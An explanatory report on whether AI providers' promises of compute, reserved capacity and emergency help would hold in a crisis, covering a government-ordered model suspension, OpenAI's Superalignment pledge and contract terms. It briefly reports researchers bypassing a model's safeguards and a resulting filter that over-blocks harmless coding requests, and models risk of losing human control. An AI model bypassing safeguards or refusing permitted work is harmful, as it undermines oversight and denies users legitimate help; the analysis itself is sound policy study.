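# Whether compute and emergency help promised by AI providers would be available in a crisis

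## What AI providers promise and what counts as stress

Few users of AI models own the hardware the models run on. A hospital or bank that relies on a model pays a company for access, and that company rents much of its hardware from others. *Compute* means the chips, and the power and data centres that run them. A *provider* is a company that supplies models or compute. Providers promise more than ordinary service. Some reserve capacity for paying customers, some offer free use or expert staff to people fighting off an attack, and some have pledged part of their compute to research on making AI safe. There is little direct evidence of how well providers keep such promises in a severe crisis, so any judgement rests partly on smaller disruptions and partly on reasoning from cloud computing, finance and emergency planning.

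Suppose a hospital network is under cyberattack. Intruders have locked its patient records, and its small security team is using an AI model to read logs, work out how the intruders got in and write repairs. The network had planned for this with a *reservation*, a contract under which the model's provider sets aside capacity for a customer for a stated period. Late on a Friday afternoon, the government orders the provider to suspend its newest models, and by evening the team has lost access to its main tool.

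The hospital is invented, but the order has a precedent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, which develops the Claude models, received the directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. It barred all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in a programme named Project Glasswing had access to it, for defensive cybersecurity, so some of the people who lost access were defending against cyberattacks. General access returned on 1 July, after a suspension that McCann (2026) counts as 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

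On that Friday evening, the hospital's contract is still in force and the chips are still running, but the hospital doesn't have permission to use the one model its plans depend on. An older model may do part of the job. Whether anyone owes the hospital more than that depends on who backs the promise and what they agreed to.

### From the chip to the customer

The chain starts with the chip. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The chips sit in data centres, which need electricity to run them and, in most designs, water to cool them. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a US think tank, puts the cooling water used by a medium-sized centre at about 110 million gallons a year and warns that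 a cooling failure can shut down or even destroy the equipment.

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent these machines from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft to train and run their models. Customers buy access to the finished models, either from the developer or through a cloud company that resells them.

In practice the links overlap. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops its own models. Cloud companies increasingly view Anthropic as a competitor, and it struggles to get enough capacity from them, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). One response is a plan for Anthropic to lease computing capacity in data centres run by outside partners, who would also supply the land and power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026).

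Each link in the compute supply chain has its own contract, and the terms differ widely. Anthropic's deal with Amazon runs to 2036, and Anthropic can leave only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, runs into 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027. A developer that sold three-year reservations on capacity its supplier could withdraw on 90 days' notice would be promising customers a guarantee it did not have itself, and they would have no easy way to know.

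### Three uses for the same chips

AI developers draw on one stock of compute for the three uses described in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026): capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods; safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm; and serving customers. A chip in use for one is unavailable for the other two. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded its supply.

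In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. At most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers, and the rest covered training, research, the company's own use of Claude, and free users. Safety took about 6 percent of research compute in the one week of 2026 for which Gan cites a figure. That would be roughly 4 percent of total compute if the week was typical and spending is proportional to compute use, but neither assumption is certain.

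On these numbers, a large developer would have a lot of compute to move in an emergency. It could use *preemption*, which means stopping one user's work to give its capacity to another, such as halting a training run so that hospitals can use the machines. But Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them, and Gan suggests that this could include compute built for training. A bigger limit is that the developer has to choose to preempt. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between its uses. So if a developer claims a shortage in a crisis, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it lacks chips or is unwilling to interrupt its research.

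### Four kinds of promise

The promises differ most in who could make the provider keep them.

| Promise | Who makes it | To whom | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of compute for safety research | An AI developer | The public, and the developer's own researchers | Nobody outside the company, by contract |
| Reserved customer capacity | An AI developer or a cloud company | A paying customer | The customer, under the contract |
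| Emergency credits, access and staff | An AI developer or a cloud company | Defenders, victims of an incident, governments | Nobody, unless the parties have signed an agreement |
| Capacity for a public reserve | A cloud company or an AI developer | A government | The government, if a contract or a statute backs the promise |

A promise of compute for safety work is usually a *pledge*, a public promise of resources that no outside party can enforce by contract. In the best-known pledge, made in 2023, OpenAI offered 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for work on controlling superintelligent AI. Compliance is also hard to measure. Gan observes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, because genuine safety work can also make a model more capable. A developer could therefore appear to meet its percentage by relabelling capability research as safety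 research.

Reserved capacity looks much firmer, since the customer pays for it and can sue. OpenAI sells Guaranteed Capacity with commitments of one to three years, and access depends on how much the customer agrees to spend. TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'* reports that the product is meant for companies that run large applications without interruption, and that eligible customers can request more than a billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per minute. OpenAI describes this as "guaranteed access to shared capacity", which sounds more like a strong claim on a common pool than machines set aside for one customer.

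Emergency help comes as money, access or people. The money is usually a *usage credit*, which is prepaid or donated use of a provider's service. It lets the hospital run the model during the attack, provided the model is running. The similarly named *service credit* only reduces a later bill when a provider misses its promised availability. Access can matter more than either credit, since a defender with unlimited credits still needs the provider's approval to use a restricted model such as Mythos 5.

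A public reserve would be compute that a government can call on in an emergency. Anthropic has made the US government a related promise of "a significant compute allocation", along with dedicated teams, but the compute is to support testing and research in ordinary times. A true reserve is expensive because much of it stands idle. The American Security Project argues for keeping spare compute available, and notes that a fully fault-tolerant data centre duplicates everything in it, including power, cooling and AI hardware, while demand for AI compute already exceeds supply.

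### Five kinds of stress

*Stress* here means any event that makes a promise harder to keep. It comes in five forms.

A **demand surge** is the most ordinary kind of stress. Anthropic says that it has consistently had more customer demand than compute, and that when it runs short, it buys short-term capacity at a higher price per unit. If a serious software flaw sent thousands of organisations to the same model in one week, the surge would worsen an existing shortage.

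**Physical loss** means that equipment, or the power or water it depends on, is destroyed or shut down. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

In a **safety incident**, a provider finds that a model is dangerous or that its safeguards can be bypassed, and restricts or stops it. A restriction can reduce the service without shutting it down. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. The hospital's engineers would be doing this kind of work when writing repairs at night.

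A **government order** requires a provider to withdraw or divert a service. The June directive is an example. It resulted from the same Amazon finding, which therefore led to two kinds of stress within days.

**Financial distress** is the one form of stress where Anthropic has a visible exposure but no failure so far. Many of its supply contracts are *take-or-pay*, meaning that it pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. The company has committed about $518 billion over a decade and owes roughly 80 percent of that regardless of use, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). The full commitment averages some $50 billion a year, against revenue running at about $46 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses the mismatch between these long commitments and customers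 who can leave at any time. (An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public.) The totals are uncertain because Anthropic blanked out the aggregate in its public filing. Outside estimates run as high as $807 billion because they add firm obligations to spending that may never happen, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

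### Failing together, and failing at the wrong time

Careful customers avoid depending on one supplier by arranging *failover*, which means moving work to another system or provider when the first one fails. Failover protects them only to the extent that the backup is independent of what it replaces. In a *correlated failure*, several systems or providers fail together because they share a cause or because one failure causes the next.

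The June suspension shows how easily a backup can fail along with the system it is meant to replace. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and both became unavailable on the same evening. Buying Fable 5 through a second cloud company would not have helped, because the suspension also covered AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform. On the day Anthropic announced the models' return, it could give no date for those three platforms. Older Claude models kept working, so a hospital that had tested its procedures on one of them would have been much better off than one with three contracts for Fable 5.

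In finance, *wrong-way risk* is the risk that a promise is least likely to be kept when it is most needed. For example, a bank might buy protection against a property crash from an insurer whose own wealth is all in property. The protection looks sound until the crash, when the bank makes its claim and the insurer has no money to pay it.

Emergency cyber help may have this defect. A model that is good at finding and fixing flaws is also good at exploiting them, so a wave of attacks would increase demand from defenders while giving governments and developers their strongest reason to restrict the model. This is an inference from one episode, in which nobody reported a wave of attacks. Still, the government was worried in June about a way to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities, which is the same skill defenders pay for.

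Some kinds of stress would leave a developer with spare compute. If it has signed take-or-pay contracts and its customers leave, it will have many idle chips and might easily grant a request for emergency capacity. But it would be short of money for donated credits and response staff. A later section on estimating how much promised capacity would remain in a crisis expresses both ideas as formulas.

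### Five questions for any promise

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that most AI safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and leave the response to be improvised. The paper proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file "if-then" plans in advance, stating the thresholds for action, the actions, and the resources behind them. Companies might also post bonds and lose them if they failed to act. Mengesha expects resistance, because written thresholds limit flexibility and badly set ones cause false alarms, but thinks that openness could improve coordination a good deal even without legal force. That seems right for planners, who can work around gaps they know about, but it would give the hospital no right to demand help from anyone.

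The registry's contents, with time added, come down to five questions that one can put to any promise of compute or help:

1. **How much?** A number of chips, tokens per minute, dollars or staff hours. Anthropic's "significant compute allocation" has no number, so nobody could show that the company had fallen short of it.
2. **On what trigger?** The *trigger* is the event or decision that releases the promised resource. It matters who declares it. If the provider alone decides that an emergency exists, the promise is close to optional.
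3. **How soon?** The hospital needs help within hours. Capacity that arrives after a week of approvals is of use mainly for rebuilding.
4. **For how long?** In June a backup arrangement would have had to last 19 days, and longer for customers who bought through a cloud company.
5. **With what remedy?** This means what the customer gets if the provider fails to deliver. A service credit repays part of a bill. A bond costs the provider money. *Escrow*, an arrangement in which an independent party holds an asset and releases it on agreed conditions, could in principle put the missing resource itself into the hospital's hands, if the asset is one that the hospital can run without the provider.

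## Compute pledged to safety work inside a company

When a provider discovers that a model is dangerous, its researchers need compute to find the cause and train a fix, as Anthropic did with its new filter for Fable 5. That compute comes from the same pool as the company's other work. A pledge of compute for safety research could settle who gets it before teams disagree. Most of the public evidence on how such pledges work in practice comes from one case, at OpenAI.

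### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Within a year, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, moving its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

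The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened to the compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between OpenAI's quarterly budget reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

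Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not answer his request for comment. But Leike made part of the same complaint under his own name when he left, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". There is therefore fairly good evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence on the exact amount.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, this is an observed case of pledged compute shrinking during a company upheaval, because the allocation depended on one person's standing.

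In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, and on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

OpenAI disputes that it owed the compute to this team. In the summer of 2024, US senators asked whether the company would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that the company continued to uphold it. Altman repeated this in public. The original announcement gives him some support, since OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the new team its chief research bet, and expected many other teams to contribute.

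But aligning superintelligence is a much narrower purpose than safety in general. If ordinary safety work on current products counts, OpenAI could reach 20 percent partly with work it would have done anyway. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI also gave no figure for the compute used so far. Altman was vaguer in 2026, when he told the New Yorker that OpenAI would "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. The four years run until July 2027, so the company still has time to keep the promise as worded.

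### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and then the bulk in the fourth. The pledge was ambiguous because "compute secured" is a quantity of chips, while research uses chip-hours. It could fairly be read as a fifth of the chips for four years or as a budget equal to a fifth of one year's chip-hours. The first would provide four times as many chip-hours as the second.

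Growth in compute makes the choice matter even more. If, for illustration, OpenAI had 1 unit of compute in 2023 and tripled it every year, it would have 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in successive years, or 40 unit-years in all. The table shows the percentage of the company's compute that safety work would get.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
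| 20 percent of all compute, old and new | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 percent of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 5 percent of the 2023 stock, every year | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 percent of the 2023 stock for three years, then the remaining 14 percent | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The words "secured to date" rule out the top row, although most people probably understood the announcement that way. All the other rows fit the announcement, and in each of them safety gets less than 1 percent of the company's compute in the final year. Faster growth would make that share even smaller. If compute quadrupled every year, a steady 5 percent of the 2023 stock would end below 0.1 percent of the total.

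The same arithmetic affects how to interpret the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months after the announcement. At the assumed growth rate, OpenAI's compute would have grown about 2.5 times by then, so a steady 5 percent of the 2023 stock would have been about 2 percent of the new total. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, the team was at or somewhat below the pace that this weak reading of the promise requires. If it is a share of the 2023 stock, the team was far below that pace, although OpenAI could still claim to be on schedule if it planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. Neither comparison counts safety work elsewhere in OpenAI. It is hard to show that OpenAI broke its promise, mainly because the promise guaranteed so little.

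The pledge also had no trigger that would release more compute if a model turned out to be dangerous. Because the guaranteed compute was calculated from a fixed base, it would become a smaller share of the company's total as the company grew and its models became more capable.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's figure for safety compute is a measurement, not a promise. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI systems now do, how well people oversee them, and how the company divides its compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety received an estimated share of about 6 percent of research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety's share was about 12 percent for the research that AI itself carried out.

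The estimate depends on how Anthropic labels its work. The company counted jobs that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and so calls the estimate conservative, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. If a tenth of research compute went to such jobs, crediting half of it to safety would raise the estimate from 6 to 11 percent. Gan describes the labels as best-effort and notes that Anthropic plans its compute as a total rather than by workload. Planning this way does not automatically produce the accounts an auditor would need.

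Even a perfect measure of compute would miss some of the effort that goes into safety. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as reported in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A team of fifty people reading a model's outputs may use few chips and still do valuable work.

Anthropic's 6 percent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent because Anthropic measured a share of research compute in one week, while OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured by a date in 2023. Anthropic's figure is more useful to outsiders in one respect, since the company can repeat the measurement and they can track how it changes. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures. It expects the figures to change if companies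 coordinate to slow down.

### Who should give up the compute

Neither company's figure shows how much compute safety should get, or who should give up compute to provide it. Gan studies this question with an economic model in which one AI company divides a growing stock of compute and a regulator can dictate the split. The starting split is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The company takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts, and the danger during that time is a permanent loss of human control.

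Gan assumes that the chance of that catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, a number from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Gan also runs the model with an assumed chance of 25 percent. The model estimates how much a change in the split would help under each assumption, but it doesn't test either one.

Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge reduces all later danger in the same proportion. Half of the initial learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The rest grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it. If *s* is the safety share in percent, the rate of learning relative to the start is

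½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5)

Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Taking the extra compute from customers would reduce their service but keep new capabilities on schedule. If it came from capability research instead, progress would slow. Halving the research share would extend the 18 months by about four months, giving safety researchers more time before each new capability appears. But the delay would also leave people exposed to existing models for longer, and it would postpone both better models and the point when capability research is finished and its chips can go to customers.

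In Gan's baseline, where the safety compute should come from depends on how much compute customers could use once capability research is finished. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute, delaying the research loses a lot, so the safety compute should come from customers. If they could use less than that, capability research should give up some compute too. If research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, it should give some up in every case. Anthropic spends more than that share on everything other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that more safety compute there should come from slowing capability work. The conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because not all of that spending is research.

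The timing of the compute also matters. Gan compares several plans that each reduce the value of the service customers receive over the 18 months by 11.5 percent. Keeping safety's share of compute at 14.8 percent throughout cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Starting the share at 25.8 percent and returning it to 5 percent about a third of the way up the capability scale cuts the probability to 52.1 percent. A twelve-step plan that starts with more than a third of all compute on safety cuts it to 51 percent.

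Using compute for safety early works best because the knowledge gained protects against danger in every later period. It also takes less from customers, since the models they lose time on are weaker and the stock of chips is smaller. With the lower starting probability, the twelve-step plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25 to about 14 percent. The model calculates this risk as 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the danger added up over the whole period. The plan cuts *H* by nearly half at both starting probabilities, although the risk falls by less at the lower one.

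If Gan is right about timing, a pledge that delivers most of its compute in the fourth year delivers it too late, and a company could not make up for years of too little safety research by moving all its chips to safety after a scare. But the model covers research over months, so we can learn little from it about the hours after an incident, when even a small team might badly need a large block of chips for a day.

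Gan's weakest assumption is about enforcement, since the regulator in the model can see what every chip is doing and the company has no aims of its own. The Superalignment team's experience was close to the opposite. Gan does test what happens when safety work also speeds up capability research. A regulator who fixes the shares without knowing about this overlap could leave the risk as much as 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Not knowing how productive safety research is adds much less risk, at most about 0.15 points at the same budget in the cases without that overlap. Even the chosen plan leaves a 98 percent chance of catastrophe if safety research is weak, carries over poorly to stronger models and also advances capability.

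### Minimum shares and thresholds

The AI Futures Project would replace voluntary pledges with regulation. According to Gan's summary of the proposal, companies would have to give minimum shares of their compute to customers and to transparent safety research. They would also face limits on the model they use for research and a ceiling on monthly risk. A legal minimum set as a share of current compute would grow with the company, so it would not shrink the way OpenAI's pledge does.

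Setting minimums for both customers and safety also limits the compute left for capability research. If customers must get at least 40 percent and safety at least 10 percent, to use invented numbers, capability research can get no more than 50 percent. The company cannot protect its research by rationing customers below their minimum. Gan also cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is far below a third, but the difference in effort is smaller than that gap suggests because research budgets cover staff as well as chips.

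A company could instead redirect compute when a model reaches a threshold. Gan suggests that a company could implement its plan as a set of shares that change at capability milestones outsiders can observe. This would give emergency planners a written trigger, which the OpenAI pledge lacked, but choosing the threshold is difficult. One based on visible danger would be easy to defend politically, but it would release the compute late, and Gan's results favour using it early. A threshold set at the first AI that can automate coding would fit Gan's model much better, but the company would have to give up compute before anything had gone wrong. A company that tests its own models would also have a reason to find that they fall just short of the threshold.

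Either rule requires someone to check how the company uses its chips. A minimum for customers would be easier to police, because cloud companies can tell whether a customer's workload is training a model or running one. A minimum for safety research would run into the relabelling problem again.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for more disclosure so that outside experts can project and publish on trends inside AI companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants national AI institutes to develop the technical means of verification together. Existing agreements do not go that far. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee but, as Gan points out, did not commit any compute to safety research.

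### The record of voluntary commitments

OpenAI's pledge is only one case. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and researching their risks to society. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met each one, accepting only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

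The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on this, and 11 of them scored zero.

The scores measure public proof of compliance, which is all an outsider can rely on. A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment without publishing any evidence, and there are good reasons to stay quiet about security.

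OpenAI's first place is also weak evidence of how much compute it gave to safety work. One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, and a company can pass by publishing enough research, however few chips it used. Press reports did not count as evidence, so Kahn's findings could not have affected the score. OpenAI could therefore rank first in the same year that its safety researchers were short of compute. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, and suggest that companies report on their progress six months later. Either requirement would have made OpenAI choose one of the interpretations in the table of possible readings.

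A company could still change its mind about a precisely worded pledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matters for compute because stopping a training run is one of the few ways to free a large block of chips quickly.

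The company is still open to pauses in principle. In June it argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. It seems to object to stopping while rivals carry on, which is understandable for a company in a race. An emergency plan that relies on chips freed by a pause would therefore need several competitors to stop at the same time.

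## Capacity sold to customers as guaranteed

A customer who reserves capacity from an AI provider has a paid contract, which OpenAI's Superalignment team did not have. How much the contract helps in a crisis depends on what the provider has agreed to set aside. Companies use "reserved" and "guaranteed" for arrangements that protect customers to very different degrees when capacity is short.

### Four things a customer can buy

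The firmest arrangement is a **named machine**, a physical server reserved for one customer. AWS, for example, rents these out. A surge in other customers' demand can't slow the server down, but if it breaks, the customer has no server until AWS supplies another. This suits organisations that run their own software. It is less useful to the hospital, because Anthropic does not provide copies of its Claude models to install.

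With AI models, customers more often buy **guaranteed throughput**, the right to process a certain amount of text per minute on machines they share with others. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, a company buys units of tokens per minute for one fixed version of a model, for at least 30 days. (A customer's software sends requests to the model through an API.) OpenAI promises these customers "prioritized compute" and a service that works 99.9 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes a newer product that measures throughput in dollars. A customer that reserves $2 a minute of one model and uses $2.75 worth pays the normal rate for the extra 75 cents. OpenAI describes the reserved amount as "available even during periods of peak demand".

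**Priority in a queue** gives faster service without reserving any capacity. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers this at a higher price per token, with no advance commitment. But OpenAI may move requests to slower standard processing if Fast mode is performing badly and the customer's own traffic is rising too quickly. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* calls such cases rare. A hospital under attack could easily meet both conditions, since its use would jump from almost nothing when many other defenders might also be using the service heavily. OpenAI also advises customers changing to a new version of a model to shift their traffic gradually over a few hours, which is too long for a team whose main model has just gone offline.

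The weakest arrangement is a discount for committed spending. AWS's Savings Plans and Google Cloud's committed use discounts lower the price for customers who promise to spend a certain amount, but neither reserves machines for them. Customers who buy AWS's spare capacity as Spot Instances pay much less and accept that AWS can take it back with two minutes' warning.

### Following a reservation through OpenAI

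Under Guaranteed Capacity, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, customers commit to spending money and get a claim on shared machines. The hospital would start by forecasting its needs. OpenAI's planning form asked customers about workload growth, capacity needs over several years, choice of cloud company, monthly usage and where data had to stay, according to *OpenAI is turning compute access into a product with Guaranteed Capacity*, a post on the personal blog maxrave.dev.

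Emergencies are hard to include in a forecast like that. OpenAI has not published prices for Guaranteed Capacity, but its Scale Tier prices give a rough idea of what preparing for one might cost. Suppose the hospital's security software normally uses GPT-5.4 to read 170,000 tokens of logs a minute and write 5,000. Each token written counts as six, so the hospital needs capacity for 200,000 tokens a minute. That is four units at $300 a day each, or $36,000 for 30 days. If an attack multiplies the hospital's use by ten, the reservation covers a tenth of what it needs. Reserving enough for the attack would cost $360,000 a month, mostly for capacity that sits idle. A reservation sized for a customer's ordinary use will therefore protect that use when other customers' demand surges, but it won't cover a surge in the customer's own demand.

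Customers commit for one, two or three years. OpenAI's product page says that discounts rise with the amount committed per year, and TechRadar also ties the price to annual spending. Quartz (2026) and Curry's *OpenAI Turns AI’s Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* (2026) instead describe discounts for longer terms. Discounts could depend on both. The customer's commitment looks firm either way. In the May 2025 version of its standard Services Agreement, OpenAI makes minimum commitments "non-cancellable" with narrow exceptions. If the agreement ends early, any unpaid part of the commitment is due at once, unless the customer ended the agreement for cause.

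OpenAI's own commitment is harder to determine. Altman said the company would sell Guaranteed Capacity until the current allocation ran out, so sales are apparently limited. He also said OpenAI would keep enough capacity for its own products, including ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex. Paying customers therefore share the machines with OpenAI itself, a very large user. Some of the capacity behind a three-year promise may not exist yet. Quartz cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told colleagues that slower revenue growth could leave the company unable to honour future computing contracts. OpenAI disputed that account. The later section on estimating capacity in a crisis discusses whether OpenAI has sold more than it could deliver.

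In normal use, OpenAI lets customers spend their commitment across its products, and it offers "guaranteed spend allocations across supported cloud providers and model families". If the government withdrew one model, as it did with Fable 5, the hospital could in principle spend the same money on another. But how much work a dollar buys depends on the model. In Fast mode, it buys 10,000 tokens of output from OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra and 50,000 from the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Under the standard agreement, OpenAI can also change its listed prices by posting the new ones 14 days in advance.

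The public terms are least detailed about what would happen in a shortage. On its Guaranteed Capacity page, OpenAI gives no uptime figure, no order in which it would cut customers off and no compensation for failing to deliver. At launch, maxrave.dev noted that OpenAI had also not disclosed the minimum commitment, which models the product included by default, how much customers could change their plans, or how the reserved capacity related to other service tiers. The planning form's web address later led to the Reserved Tier page, where OpenAI does not explain how the two products are connected. Large customers may have settled these details in private contracts, but a hospital without such a contract would have to ask about them when comparing offers.

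Anthropic used to publish more of its terms. It sold a Priority Tier, in which customers committed to a number of tokens per minute on one model version for one to twelve months. In 2025 Anthropic set an uptime target of 99.9 percent for this tier. The target in its later documentation is 99.5 percent, which allows five times as much downtime. Anthropic no longer sells the tier, and customers who still have it can't use it for the newest models or for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's help pages, companies that want committed capacity now have to contact the sales team, so outsiders can't see those terms either.

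### When the provider may stop the service

Providers add a promise of throughput to a general contract, whose terms can cancel much of that promise. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer the service "as available", with no promise that it will run without interruption. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the document 17 June 2025. The table compares these terms with OpenAI's agreement of May 2025.

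| | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspending service | Legal prohibition, breach of its rules, a risk to or attack on the service, a material rise in its cost, loss of a vendor it needs | Legal requirement, breach of its rules, a security emergency |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts, with none in advance if necessary |
| Ending the contract | Either side at any time, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice | Mainly after an uncorrected breach or insolvency |
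| Limit on damages | Fees from the past 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

OpenAI's grounds for suspension are narrower, and a ConductAtlas summary of OpenAI's business terms from 2026 gives a similar list. OpenAI also promises reasonable efforts to limit a suspension to what the emergency requires. The important difference for the hospital is that Anthropic's standard terms, read literally, could allow it to suspend a customer if a surge raised its costs far enough, and Anthropic pays more for extra capacity in a shortage. The clause on vendors would similarly pass a supplier's failure on to the hospital. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of any such suspension.

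Anthropic's terms also contain a one-sentence *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party that fails to perform because of "circumstances beyond its reasonable control". A drone strike on a data centre would almost certainly qualify. A surge in demand is more doubtful, because a court or arbitrator might well expect a company that sells capacity to plan for it. A shortage caused by a supplier would be harder to judge, because it would depend on what Anthropic could have arranged in advance.

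These are standard terms, and a customer with enough money to spend can negotiate better ones. Anthropic's document allows changes in a signed agreement. An emergency planner would benefit most from removing the right to suspend because of cost, since that right is most likely to matter when demand is high. A written order of priority, which Anthropic's standard terms don't contain, would also help.

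### What a missed guarantee pays

Providers usually compensate customers for downtime with service credits. A service-level agreement, or SLA, sets the promised uptime and the compensation for missing it. Microsoft promises 99.9 percent monthly uptime for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. If it misses that target, it credits customers 10 to 25 percent of the month's charge, according to Redress Compliance, a consultancy.

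An uptime of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A two-day outage brings the month's uptime down to 93.3 percent. Suppose a customer with a monthly bill of $100,000 loses $2 million in those two days. A 10 percent credit pays $10,000, or 0.5 percent of the loss, and the top rate of 25 percent pays $25,000. Even a full refund for the month would cover only 5 percent of the loss.

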